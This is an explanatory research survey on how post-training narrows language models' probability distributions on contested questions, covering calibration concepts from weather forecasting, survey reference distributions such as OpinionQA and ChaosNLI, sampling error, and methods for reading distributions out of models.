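# Measuring whether post-trained language models keep honest uncertainty about contested questions

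## What it means for a model to keep its uncertainty

A large language model is a neural network that, given the start of a passage, computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If the passage ends in a question with several possible answers, the model has a probability for each answer, and these probabilities can be spread across the answers or concentrated on one. Developers first train a base model, which only predicts text, and then turn it into an assistant through all later training, called post-training. Post-training often makes the probabilities far more concentrated than in the base model. This matters most on contested questions, which informed or representative people answer differently. The tools for measuring this effect come largely from meteorology, where people have argued since the 1880s about how to grade a forecast.

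A January 2025 poll by Gallup, which asked Americans how they would prefer to set their clocks, is a convenient example. *More Than Half in U.S. Want Daylight Saving Time Sunsetted* (Evans and Jones, 2025) reported that 48% chose standard time all year, 24% chose daylight saving time all year, and 19% wanted to keep switching between the two. Among people who picked one of these three options, the split is 53/26/21, rounded to 50/30/20 from here on.

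One model might give standard time a probability of 50%, daylight saving time 30% and switching 20%, while another gives them 90%, 7% and 3%. Both put the answers in the right order, so a test that scores only the top answer cannot distinguish them. But the second model understates how many people hold the minority views. Among 1,000 simulated respondents drawn from it, about 30 would want to keep changing the clocks, compared with about 200 in a real sample.

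This matters most directly to survey researchers, some of whom hope to use models in place of human respondents. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, mentions using them to pilot interventions and stress-test public policies without the cost of recruiting anyone. A legislator who relied on a panel simulated by the second model would expect almost no resistance to permanent standard time, even though about half the country wants something else.

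Ordinary users are less likely to notice the loss, because they each see one answer at a time. With the second model, nine in ten users would get standard time as the answer. The first model may not be ideal for them either. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, point out that a model that samples one view per conversation states it with full confidence and omits the others, so each user still misses the disagreement. They would prefer the model to describe the split in its answer.

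### How each stage of training bears on the spread

Pretraining produces a base model by training it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, then receives a penalty, called cross-entropy or log loss, that is larger the less probability it gave to the token that actually came next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the penalty.

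Training a model to predict text favours probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs. Suppose a phrase in the training text continues in three ways, in 50, 30 and 20 cases out of every hundred. A model that assigns them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% has an average log loss of 1.03, the lowest possible. A model that assigns 90%, 7% and 3% has a slightly lower loss on the most common continuation but a much higher loss on the other two, for an average of 1.55. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) states the general result that minimizing cross-entropy is equivalent to minimizing a measure of the gap between the model's distribution and that of the data, so the probabilities come to reflect frequencies in the training text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes log loss as a measure of coverage, since a low loss requires the model to cover as much of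 the reference text as possible.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, add an argument that trained base models should come near this ideal. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the outputs above some probability threshold, then multiplying those outputs' probabilities by some common factor, and rescaling so that everything still sums to one, would lower the loss. Training would therefore not yet have reached a minimum. The argument covers a single threshold, so it establishes less than the usual calibration tests do. It also assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment, which seems safe for large networks.

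A base model learns to match text, though, and text is a skewed sample of what people think. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. People who hate changing their clocks may likewise write about it more than people who don't mind. A base model will usually spread its probability across different answers to the clock question, but only a survey can show whether that spread matches the public's.

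Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into three kinds of optimization. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) normally comes first and teaches the model to respond to a question instead of continuing it. In Lambert's example, the prompt is about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base model Llama 3.1 405B gives the right name but continues with the governor of Florida and facts about the calendar, while a post-trained model, Tülu 3 405B, answers in two sentences and stops. SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so it still trains the model to match the distribution of its examples, but developers choose those examples to be helpful responses. If every example answers an opinion question with the same careful paragraph, a model that matches the data will produce that paragraph.

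The next stage is preference training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning then makes highly scored responses more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in May 2023, tackles the same problem by training directly on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model. Preference training changes the goal as well as the data. Wagner and Abend stress that a reward is assigned to a single response, not to a distribution. Reward alone is highest when the model puts all its probability on the best-scoring response, so developers add a penalty for moving far from the earlier model.

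Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preference with an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. Researchers coined the name in the Tülu 3 project in autumn 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 model made the method popular. The clock question has no such check, so RLVR can change a model's spread of opinion on it only indirectly, through the general effects of training on checkable problems.

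Ziaei followed one line of models through all of these stages. The test used 10,000 respondent-question pairs from the World Values Survey, covering twelve countries. Each model received a short description of a respondent and had to give that person's answer. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the respondents' answers. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's do.

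| Stage | Spread relative to people | Exact answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (Llama 3.1 70B) | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After SFT (Tülu 3) | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| After DPO | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| After RLVR | 0.60 | 50.6% |

Nearly all of the change came with SFT, which raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. The base model didn't match people exactly either, since its answers varied 22% more than theirs. This result comes from a single family of models, and a ratio of standard deviations can seem right even when the underlying shares are wrong. Still, it makes it hard to attribute the loss of spread to reinforcement learning alone.

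### Three things that "uncertainty" can mean

Researchers use "uncertainty" for at least three quantities, and much of the confusion in the literature comes from mistaking one for another.

| Quantity | What the probability is about | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | Whether the model's own answer is correct | An answer key |
| Opinion spread | Which answer a randomly chosen person would give | A survey of people |
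| Credence | Whether a disputed claim is true | Evidence and argument, with no agreed key |

The second model's 90% could be well calibrated as an answer confidence. If the question were which arrangement is most popular with Americans, the correct answer would be standard time, and a model that gets nine out of ten such questions right should assign 90% confidence to its answer. As an estimate of the share of Americans who want standard time, though, 90% is 40 points too high.

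*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) describes the opposite case, in which a predictor has a perfect opinion spread but scores badly on calibration. The paper uses a dataset in which 100 people judged how one sentence bears on another, often disagreeing, and builds an "oracle" that predicts the exact division of votes on every item. The usual test treats the majority vote as the correct answer and computes the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The oracle always picks the majority answer, so it is right 100% of the time, but its average confidence is only about 75%. Its ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier. The oracle could improve its score only by misreporting how divided people are.

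Baan and colleagues conclude that calibration on such data should mean matching the human votes. Wagner and Abend object that the share of annotators who choose a label is not the probability that the label is correct. The two claims are compatible because they concern different rows of the table.

Credence, the hardest of the three to pin down, is a degree of belief in a proposition. Wagner and Abend show how it differs from opinion spread with a question about the shape of the Earth. Based on a 2022 survey of American adults, they put the answers at roughly 80% round, 10% flat and 10% not sure. A model that reproduces those shares has the right opinion spread. If it also took 10% as the chance that the Earth is flat, its credence would be badly wrong, given the evidence available to it. Good answer confidence does not guarantee good credences either. A model whose confidence matches its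 success rate on trivia might still put 95% on one side of a moral dispute where the arguments are close to balanced, and researchers would have no answer key with which to detect the mistake.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that language models have credences but find the current evidence inconclusive. They also argue that even if models have credences, the usual methods may fail to measure them. These methods are asking the model for a percentage, repeating a question and counting the answers, and looking at the output probabilities. With counting, for example, researchers tend to infer that a model is about 95% confident if it names the same film director in 95 of 100 trials. But if it picks standard time over daylight saving time in 50 of 100 trials, the count can't show whether the model is half confident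 or is accurately representing a divided public.

A model can also have information about public opinion that its own answers don't show. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) gave 59 economic questions from a Pew survey to three base models and their post-trained versions. In one task the models answered as individual respondents, and the researchers added up the answers. In the other, the models stated the percentages directly. The researchers scored both tasks by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and runs from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. By this measure, the second clock model is 0.40 away from the public. In the largest pair, from the Olmo 3 family, the post-trained version was further from the survey results than the base model when answering as individuals (0.43 against 0.27) but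 closer when stating the percentages (0.19 against 0.22).

In the smallest pair, the base model was also slightly better at stating how people split. A score of 0.27 is not impressive, because a uniform guess over the options scores the same. Even so, ignorance of the split cannot fully explain the post-trained Olmo model's narrow answers, since it states the split fairly well when asked.

### What weather forecasters worked out first

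Forecast verification is the practice of comparing forecasts with what happened to assess their quality. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) traces its first serious debates to 1884, when J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in predicting tornadoes, in which 96.6% of 2,803 forecasts were correct. Within two months, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Tornadoes were so rare that ignoring them gave a higher percentage correct. Grading a model only by its top answer on the clock question has a similar defect, as the model gets no credit for reflecting the views of the 50% of people who chose something else.

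Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that weather forecasters often found it easier to game the scoring system than to study the weather, and proposed a score that gives them no reason to state anything other than their real estimate. Brier also grouped 85 rain forecasts by stated probability. When forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time.

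The meteorologists' website *Forecast verification* summarizes Murphy's three senses in which a forecast can be good. A forecast is consistent if it agrees with the forecaster's own best judgement, has quality if it agrees with what happened, and has value if it helps someone make a decision. "Honest" uncertainty in a language model seems to mean consistency, but nobody has a trusted way to find out a model's best judgement, so most available measurements are of quality.

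The method also applies to opinions, with each respondent corresponding to a day and each answer to a type of weather. A model that assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to the answers to the clock question is forecasting how a randomly chosen American will answer, and the survey responses are the outcomes.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. Brier's forecasters failed this test at high probabilities. The second clock model also fails it, because the answers it gives a 90% probability don't come from about 90% of people.

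Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, regardless of the outcome. A forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every morning can be well calibrated but has no sharpness. The second clock model is sharper than the first, which would be an advantage if the public were nearly unanimous.

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread. Normalized entropy runs from 0, when one answer has all the probability, to 1, when every answer has the same share. The 50/30/20 model has a normalized entropy of 0.94 and the 90/7/3 model 0.35, so a fall in entropy is a quick sign that a model's distribution has narrowed. But entropy doesn't depend on which answers hold the probability. A model that assigned 20/30/50, with half the probability on continuing to change the clocks, would also have a normalized entropy of 0.94.

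## The human answers a model is compared with

Entropy does not depend on which answers hold the probability, so a researcher also needs a record of what people answered. The shares of respondents choosing each answer form the reference distribution. Saying a model is close to "the public" means it is close to one such distribution, which depends on who answered and how the researcher counted their answers.

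### From individual answers to shares

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, define the reference distribution for a question q as

D(q) = Σ w_h F(h, q)

Here F(h, q) records the answer that respondent h chose, and w_h is that respondent's weight. The weights add up to 1, so if 1,000 respondents count equally, each has a weight of 1/1,000 and the formula gives the ordinary percentages.

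Polling organisations usually adjust the weights because some people are easier to reach than others. Suppose adults under 30 are 20% of the population but only 10% of the respondents to a poll about clocks, and 40% of them want permanent daylight saving time, compared with 20% of older adults. A simple count puts support at 22%. Doubling the weight of the younger respondents, and slightly reducing everyone else's, gives the correct figure of 24%. Weighting only corrects for characteristics the pollster has measured. If people who hate changing their clocks are more likely to respond at every age, weighting by age won't correct for that.

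Researchers also have to decide what to do with people who don't pick a side. In the Gallup clock poll, about 9% of respondents chose none of the three arrangements, and leaving them out raised support for standard time from 48% to 53%. Santurkar and colleagues leave out refusals and compare them separately. Leaving them out is reasonable when few people refuse, but dropping a large "don't know" group would make the public look more decided than it is.

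The format of the answers matters too. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, Lee, An and Thorne (2023) used one dataset whose creators had converted annotators' scores on a scale into three categories. Most of the models they tested agreed less often with these converted labels than with the original labels, and they suspect that the conversion caused this.

### Surveys and annotation datasets

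Santurkar and colleagues used their formula to build OpinionQA, which has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 American polls by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. The polls ran from 2017 to 2021 and covered subjects such as guns, privacy and family life. Pew recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen addresses and reaches households without internet access by phone or by giving them tablets. The data include survey weights and respondents' personal characteristics, so researchers can calculate separate answer distributions for 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.

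GlobalOpinionQA extends the idea to other countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built it from 2,203 questions in Pew's international surveys and 353 in the World Values Survey. The questions include whether men make better business executives than women and whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce. For each country, the researchers divided the number of people who chose an option by the number who answered, without applying survey weights.

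The World Values Survey is also often used on its own as a reference. *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, a page from the German social science archive GESIS, lists 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories for the survey's seventh wave, most of them interviewed face to face. The American fieldwork took place in April and May 2017, so a researcher who tests a 2026 model against it is comparing the model with nine-year-old opinions. Any change in public opinion since then will look like an error by the model. An eighth wave began in January 2024 and should finish this year, according to the Center for Political Studies' page *World Values Survey*.

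Other datasets record judgements about particular pieces of text. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, the dataset behind the "oracle" that scored badly on calibration. Its annotators read a short context and a statement, then decided whether the statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. In another part of the dataset, they chose the likelier of two explanations for a story. ChaosNLI has 4,645 items with 100 answers each. For the three-way task, the researchers deliberately chose items on which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed, so this part of the dataset has more disagreement than ordinary data for the task.

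*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collects people's judgements of chatbot safety. Raters read conversations in which a user had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful, then answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about whether the last reply was harmful, biased or misleading. One set has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in the United States and India. The other has 350 conversations, and the same 104 Americans rated all of them. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human behaviour, turns the larger set into 27,748 questions.

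### How much the shares vary by chance

The share of respondents who choose each answer would differ slightly in another sample. For a simple random sample of n people, the standard error of a share p is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the share is 60% and there are 100 respondents, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error is about a third as large, at 1.5 points, and the interval runs from about 57% to 63%.

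| Source | Respondents behind each distribution | Standard error of a 60% share |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 2,524 to 10,221, depending on the poll | 0.5 to 1.0 points |
| World Values Survey, one country | Usually at least 1,000 to 1,500 (effective size) | 1.3 to 1.5 points |
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 4.9 points |
| DICES, 350 conversations | 104 | 4.8 points |
| DICES, 990 conversations | 60 to 70 | 5.9 to 6.3 points |

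The OpinionQA figures are slightly too low because they ignore weighting. Unequal weights make a sample less informative than its size suggests. If half of 1,000 respondents have three times the weight of the rest, the sample is only as informative as 800 equally weighted people. The World Values Survey sets targets for this effective sample size, according to Haerpfer, Inglehart and colleagues in *World Values Survey Wave 7 (2017-2022) Cross-National Data-Set*. The target is 1,200 for most countries, 1,000 for those with fewer than two million people and 1,500 for large, diverse ones such as China, although three countries planned for less.

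This precision falls quickly when a sample is divided into groups. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) compared models with 63 groups defined by country, sex, age and education, drawn from three countries. They acknowledge that finer groups can make the reference distributions unstable. If 1,200 respondents in one country were split evenly into 21 groups, each would have about 57 people, and the standard error of a 60% share would be 6.5 percentage points.

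Chance also affects the distance between a model and the sample. A model with exactly the right 50/30/20 split on the clock question would still have an average total variation distance of about 0.05 from a sample of 100 people. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, calculated this kind of error for sets of 30 answers drawn from the true human distributions in their benchmark and found an average distance of 0.115. Researchers can correct some scores for this effect.

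Nie and colleagues recruited a second, separate panel of 100 people to label 200 items from each part of ChaosNLI. They compared the panels by Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match. The panels were between 0.04 and 0.07 apart on average, while no model they tested came closer than 0.21 to the human answers. The models' gap is far too large to be sampling noise. The second panel also helps to show that much of the disagreement among people is real, because different people reproduced it.

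Five annotators, still a common number, would not have been enough. On the three-way items, where the original votes were close, the majority answer among the 100 new annotators differed from the original majority in 25% of cases in one source collection and 32% in the other.

The standard error covers only the error from random sampling, and neither ChaosNLI nor DICES sampled people at random. For ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues recruited online workers who had passed a qualifying test, which about 40% of candidates for the three-way task failed. For DICES, Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers across 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, which is useful for comparing groups but doesn't match the makeup of the American population. Of their 104 final raters, 49 belonged to Generation Z. Even a poll with a good random sample can be wrong if people give the answers they consider respectable,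 and a bigger sample wouldn't fix that error.

### What the pooled shares hide

The same shares can also come from different populations. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Van Gogh's *Starry Night Over the Rhône*. In one population, half the viewers see a peaceful night and feel content, while the other half think of a distant home and feel sad. In the other, every viewer is torn between the two feelings. If each person gives one answer, both surveys will find 50% contentment and 50% sadness.

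A model that predicts 50/50 is equally accurate whether viewers are split into two confident camps or are each torn. Finding out how a particular viewer sees the painting helps if there are two camps, but not if viewers are torn, though more evidence might help torn viewers decide. Similarly, a legislator would want to know whether the 20% who prefer changing their clocks would fight to keep doing so or answered almost at random.

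Existing datasets do little to show whether annotators were confident or hesitant. For one ChaosNLI item, annotators read a description of a person gliding with a huge parachute and judged the statement that the person is falling to safety with it. Fifty called the statement correct and fifty chose "neither". The instructions told people who felt uncertain to choose the category they thought best, so the labels don't show who was hesitant. The "unsure" option in DICES captures some of this hesitation. Asking the same people again later would capture more, since those with firm views should mostly give the same answer.

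Li and colleagues also give a formula for what pooling loses. Let Y be the answer of a randomly chosen person to question x, and let B be the belief or interpretation behind it. Let G be a label that researchers can observe, such as the person's country or political party. Then

I(Y;B|x) = I(Y;G|x) + I(Y;B|G,x)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing improves predictions of another.

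The term on the left, I(Y;B|x), is the total information about people's answers lost by pooling. A forecaster who knows only the question minimizes expected log loss by stating the pooled shares. A forecaster who also knew each person's belief could usually do better, and I(Y;B|x) is the average improvement. Labels alone provide I(Y;G|x) of that improvement, because groups differ in their answers. The rest, I(Y;B|G,x), arises because people with the same label hold different beliefs.

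In the painting example, pooling loses no information if every viewer is torn, because knowing their beliefs doesn't help. If the viewers form two confident, opposing camps of equal size, pooling loses one bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Now suppose the viewers come equally from two countries, and 80% of people in one country are content compared with 20% in the other. Knowing a viewer's country turns a 50/50 forecast into an 80/20 one, which recovers 0.28 bits. The other 0.72 bits come from differences within each country.

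By the chain rule for mutual information, I(Y;B|x) + I(Y;G|B,x) always equals I(Y;G|x) + I(Y;B|G,x). In the formula, Li and colleagues set I(Y;G|B,x) to zero, which assumes that the label gives no further information about the answer once a person's belief is known. This could fail if, for example, two people saw the painting in the same way but their languages led them to different words for the feeling. The two terms on the right would then add up to more than I(Y;B|x), the information lost by pooling.

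Some evidence suggests that labels recover only a small part of the loss. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a finding that characteristics such as age, gender and education explain less than 10% of the variation in people's judgements on most subjective tasks. Variation isn't the same as mutual information, and some of the unexplained variation must be hesitation. But matching a model to Democrats and Republicans separately doesn't guarantee that it represents the views within each party. Li and colleagues designed a training method, BGPO, to estimate the beliefs themselves. Nobody can observe the beliefs behind real survey answers, so they used artificial raters that followed known rules to test whether BGPO recovered the right beliefs.

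### Matching each question but not the people

Comparing answers one question at a time also misses how people's answers are related. Suppose half the public supports only policy A and the other half supports only policy B. A model that answers the two questions independently can match both 50% figures exactly, but a quarter of its simulated people will then support both policies and another quarter will support neither, although no one in the public holds either combination of views. The model has the right marginal distributions, which describe each question separately, but the wrong joint distribution, which describes combinations of answers.

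Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. They tried two ways of making a small model, phi-3, answer like a member of each group. They either described the group in the prompt or used OpinionGPT, an existing set of models fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of each group. They drew 500 answers to each question and checked both the share of each answer and the correlations between questions.

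Fine-tuning gave the better match on individual questions, but prompting was slightly better at reproducing the correlations, and neither came close to the human pattern. A researcher who looked only at individual questions would have chosen fine-tuning without seeing that it reproduced the correlations poorly. The test is fairly coarse because each correlation compares the average answers of just ten groups, not individual people's answers. A model could pass it and still produce individuals with implausible combinations of views.

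### Whether the division of opinion is the right standard

All of these measurements assume that a model's probabilities should match the division of human opinion. Supporters of pluralistic alignment, the project of making models represent the range of views in a population, have good reasons for this assumption when the question is about values. There is no answer key for how best to arrange the clocks, and winning a poll doesn't make an answer correct, so a model that gives only the majority view drops the others for no good reason. Nie and colleagues make a related argument about language. The meaning of a sentence depends partly on how people understand it, so if they reliably understand it in two ways, a good model of language should reflect both.

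Santurkar and colleagues, who created the survey dataset OpinionQA, describe it as "a probe rather than a benchmark" and warn that exactly matching American opinion may be undesirable, since some of those opinions are prejudiced. Durmus and colleagues, who also created a survey dataset, say they are measuring which views models over- or under-represent, and they make no claim about how much each view should be represented.

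The clearest problem is that members of the public are sometimes wrong. Some believe the Earth is flat, for example. One reply is to use survey shares only for contested questions and an answer key for the rest. This works for the shape of the Earth, but many questions fall between the two groups. OpinionQA, for instance, includes a question about whether organic fruit and vegetables are healthier, which is partly a matter of evidence. Whoever sorts the questions has to decide which are settled, and people disagree about that too.

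Some minority answers are mistakes rather than opinions. Nie and colleagues checked their annotators on items where more than 95% of an earlier group had agreed, and the average annotator still gave a different answer about 8% of the time. So when 7 of 100 annotators say that a woman wearing headphones is definitely listening to music, they may believe it, or they may have clicked too quickly. A 50/50 split is much harder to explain by mistakes, so large minorities are better evidence of real disagreement than small ones.

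It is also unclear whose opinions should count. Durmus and colleagues report that 41% of respondents in the United States, 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia chose a strong economy over a good democracy when asked which was more important. Averaging the three countries equally gives 58%, which describes none of them well. Weighting by population would give more influence to large countries, and the equal groups in DICES give more influence to small minorities.

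Naming a population in the question solves part of this problem. If a model is asked how Russians would answer, its response can be compared with Russians' actual answers, and it can be right about both Russians and Americans. Most users don't name a population, however, and Santurkar and colleagues point out that one default answer cannot match both Democrats and Republicans on an issue that divides them. Researchers can still check whether training moved a model away from a given group, but they need a further argument to say which group it should have stayed close to.

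Expert labels raise a similar difficulty. Each of the 350 conversations in the smaller DICES set has a safety label from a specialist as well as 104 lay ratings. The specialist may know that a reply contains dangerous medical advice, while the lay raters may be better judges of whether it insults people like them. The dataset keeps the two apart, which seems better than averaging them. But a single expert label cannot show how much experts disagree, so it cannot replace a distribution.

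A model's own credence in a disputed claim may differ from public opinion. If its credence were 80% while the public was evenly split, answering 50% to match the public would misreport its uncertainty. The model could state both figures, but researchers can use a survey to check only its estimate of public opinion.

### Questions that events will settle

Researchers can test some of a model's credences without relying on anyone's opinion by asking forecasting questions, such as whether a bill to end clock changes will become law by the end of next year. People can reasonably disagree about this today, but by then everyone will know the answer. Researchers can record the model's probabilities now and later score them against what happened, as Brier did with rain forecasts. If 60% of the public expects the bill to pass, copying that figure will help the model's score only if it is a good forecast.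 If the outcome is later than the model's training data, the model can't have memorised it.

One outcome provides little evidence about whether a probability was accurate, since an event with a 30% chance often happens. Researchers need many questions. Even if 100 unrelated events each had exactly a 70% chance, the proportion that occurred would have a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Questions about the same election or war provide less evidence, because one surprise can affect all the answers.

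The method also works only for predictions, such as whether the bill will pass and perhaps whether people will then sleep better or have fewer car accidents. It can't settle a question like how much an hour of evening light is worth compared with a safer walk to school in the morning, but a survey can at least record how people weigh the two.

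## Reading a probability distribution out of a model

To compare a model with a survey, researchers need the model's distribution over the survey's answers. There are three main ways to get it, called readouts. Researchers can look up the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters, ask for an answer many times and count the results, or ask the model to write down percentages. These readouts can give very different distributions for the same model, so a claim that training narrowed the model's distribution depends on which readout was used.

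### Token probabilities over the option letters

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the usual procedure. The prompt gives the question, lists the options as A, B, C and so on, and ends with "Answer:". The researchers take the model's next-token probability for each option letter and divide it by the sum of those probabilities, so that the results add up to 1.

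Rescaling the answer probabilities to sum to 1 can hide how often a model declines to answer. Suppose a model answering the clock question gives 30% to A (standard time), 18% to B (daylight saving time) and 12% to C (switching). These add up to 60%, and dividing each by 0.6 gives 50/30/20, which matches the public exactly. But the other 40% might be on the word "I", as in "I don't have personal opinions", in which case the model often declines to answer the question.

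Researchers can check for this by reporting how much probability the options had before the division. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) did so for prompts with two possible completions and found some evidence that the two held a reduced share of the total probability. The study compared two ways of training new beliefs into Llama 3.3 70B. On fictional entities, one method trailed the other by 33.8 percentage points when measured by token probabilities, but by only 15.8 points when measured by sampled answers.

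One pass through the model gives the whole distribution of token probabilities, so reading them takes little computation and involves no sampling error. But the researcher needs access to them, and many commercial services list only the most probable tokens. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's service returned the top 20. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could see only five, so they gave any missing option either the probability left over from the listed tokens or the smallest listed probability, whichever was lower. A rule like this matters most for rare opinions, which a model is likely to lose when its distribution narrows.

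The method also works best when each option is a single token. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) calculated that each distribution over 300 airports with three-letter codes would need 300 to 900 passes.

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, add a further difficulty. Ahnert and colleagues read the probabilities at the first token after the reasoning. By then the reasoning may have settled on an answer. If r is a piece of reasoning and a is an answer, the model's overall probability for a is

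P(a) = Σ P(r) P(a | r)

A single reading gives P(a | r), the probability of answer a given one chain of reasoning r. A model could reason its way to standard time in half of its attempts and to daylight saving time in the other half, yet each reading would show almost complete certainty. To see this spread, the researcher has to repeat the reasoning and take a reading each time.

### Repeated sampling

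In repeated sampling, the researcher asks the same question in many separate conversations, takes one answer from each, and counts how often each option comes up. If the model always replies with only a letter and the researcher does not alter its probabilities, the shares will approach the token probabilities as the number of samples grows. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that the two agreed closely on multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey.

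Models don't always reply with a letter alone. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable option letter with the answer that six post-trained models wrote, using 414 opinion questions. The two differed in 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13% for the largest. Some replies opened with a word such as "Sure", and the smallest model refused to answer about half the questions. Those models are now old, but Ahnert and colleagues (2025) still found that token-probability methods produced invalid answers more often than other methods, especially with reasoning models.

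Sampling also has a normalization problem, because evaluators must decide what to do with refusals and unreadable replies. If 40 of 100 replies are refusals and the rest divide 30/18/12, dropping the refusals gives the same misleading 50/30/20 as before. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) drop unreadable replies but report their rate separately. To correct for chance, they take the measured total variation distance and subtract the average distance that a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws. A score of 0 therefore means that the model does as well as a perfect sampler would on average.

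The result also depends on temperature, a setting that raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them all to sum to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change, and as T approaches 0 the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) included a version with five samples at a temperature of 0.7. That temperature turns a 50/30/20 split into about 57/28/15, and with five samples every share is a multiple of 20%.

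Drawing more samples may not help if the model's distribution is narrow. Huang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B 300 times to name one destination for a traveller leaving Indianapolis. At a temperature of 1, it named Chicago's O'Hare airport 97% of the time and Chicago's Midway the rest. When they instead asked it 18 times to write out a full distribution, the answers covered 34 destinations. They had no data on real travellers for this test, so it shows how much the two methods differ but not which is more accurate.

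Survey researchers who use language models often describe a different person in each prompt instead of repeating one prompt. The answers can then vary between descriptions, but a model may still answer almost identically each time it gets the same description. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, chose 100 combinations of a person and an opinion question and asked GPT-4o about each 50 times. For 57 of the combinations, it gave the same answer every time.

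### Verbalized distributions

A verbalized distribution is a distribution the model writes out when asked, such as "A: 50%, B: 30%, C: 20%". In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) showed the model five examples of the format, warned it not to copy their percentages, and then asked how a named group would answer. When they couldn't read a reply as a distribution, they asked again at higher temperatures until they could. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* averages three replies, rescales any whose percentages don't add up to 100, and discards invalid ones.

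Asking the model to write out percentages takes one or a few calls and works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. It also lets the researcher ask directly about a population. But the percentages are generated text, and nothing in the procedure ensures that a written "30%" matches how often the model would choose that option itself.

Meister and colleagues also tried a method between sampling and verbalizing, where the model writes 30 answers in a row, such as "ABBBAABD...". The earlier answers are in the model's context, so it can balance later ones against them, which it can't do across separate conversations.

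### How far the readouts disagree

In 2024, Meister and colleagues compared these methods on political opinions, answers from different countries, and people's interest in reading particular books. The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers, so lower is better.

| Model | Verbalized | 30 answers in a row | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, rescaled by temperature |
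|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |

A uniform guess scored 0.363, which was better than the raw token probabilities of any of the three models. Earlier work on opinion surveys had mostly relied on those probabilities, and Meister and colleagues concluded that it had underestimated the models. The last column shows the effect of rescaling by temperature, which flattens a distribution without changing the order of the answers. This halved GPT-4's error, so most of GPT-4's problem was that its distributions were too concentrated. Llama 3 barely improved, which suggests that its probabilities were wrong in other ways too.

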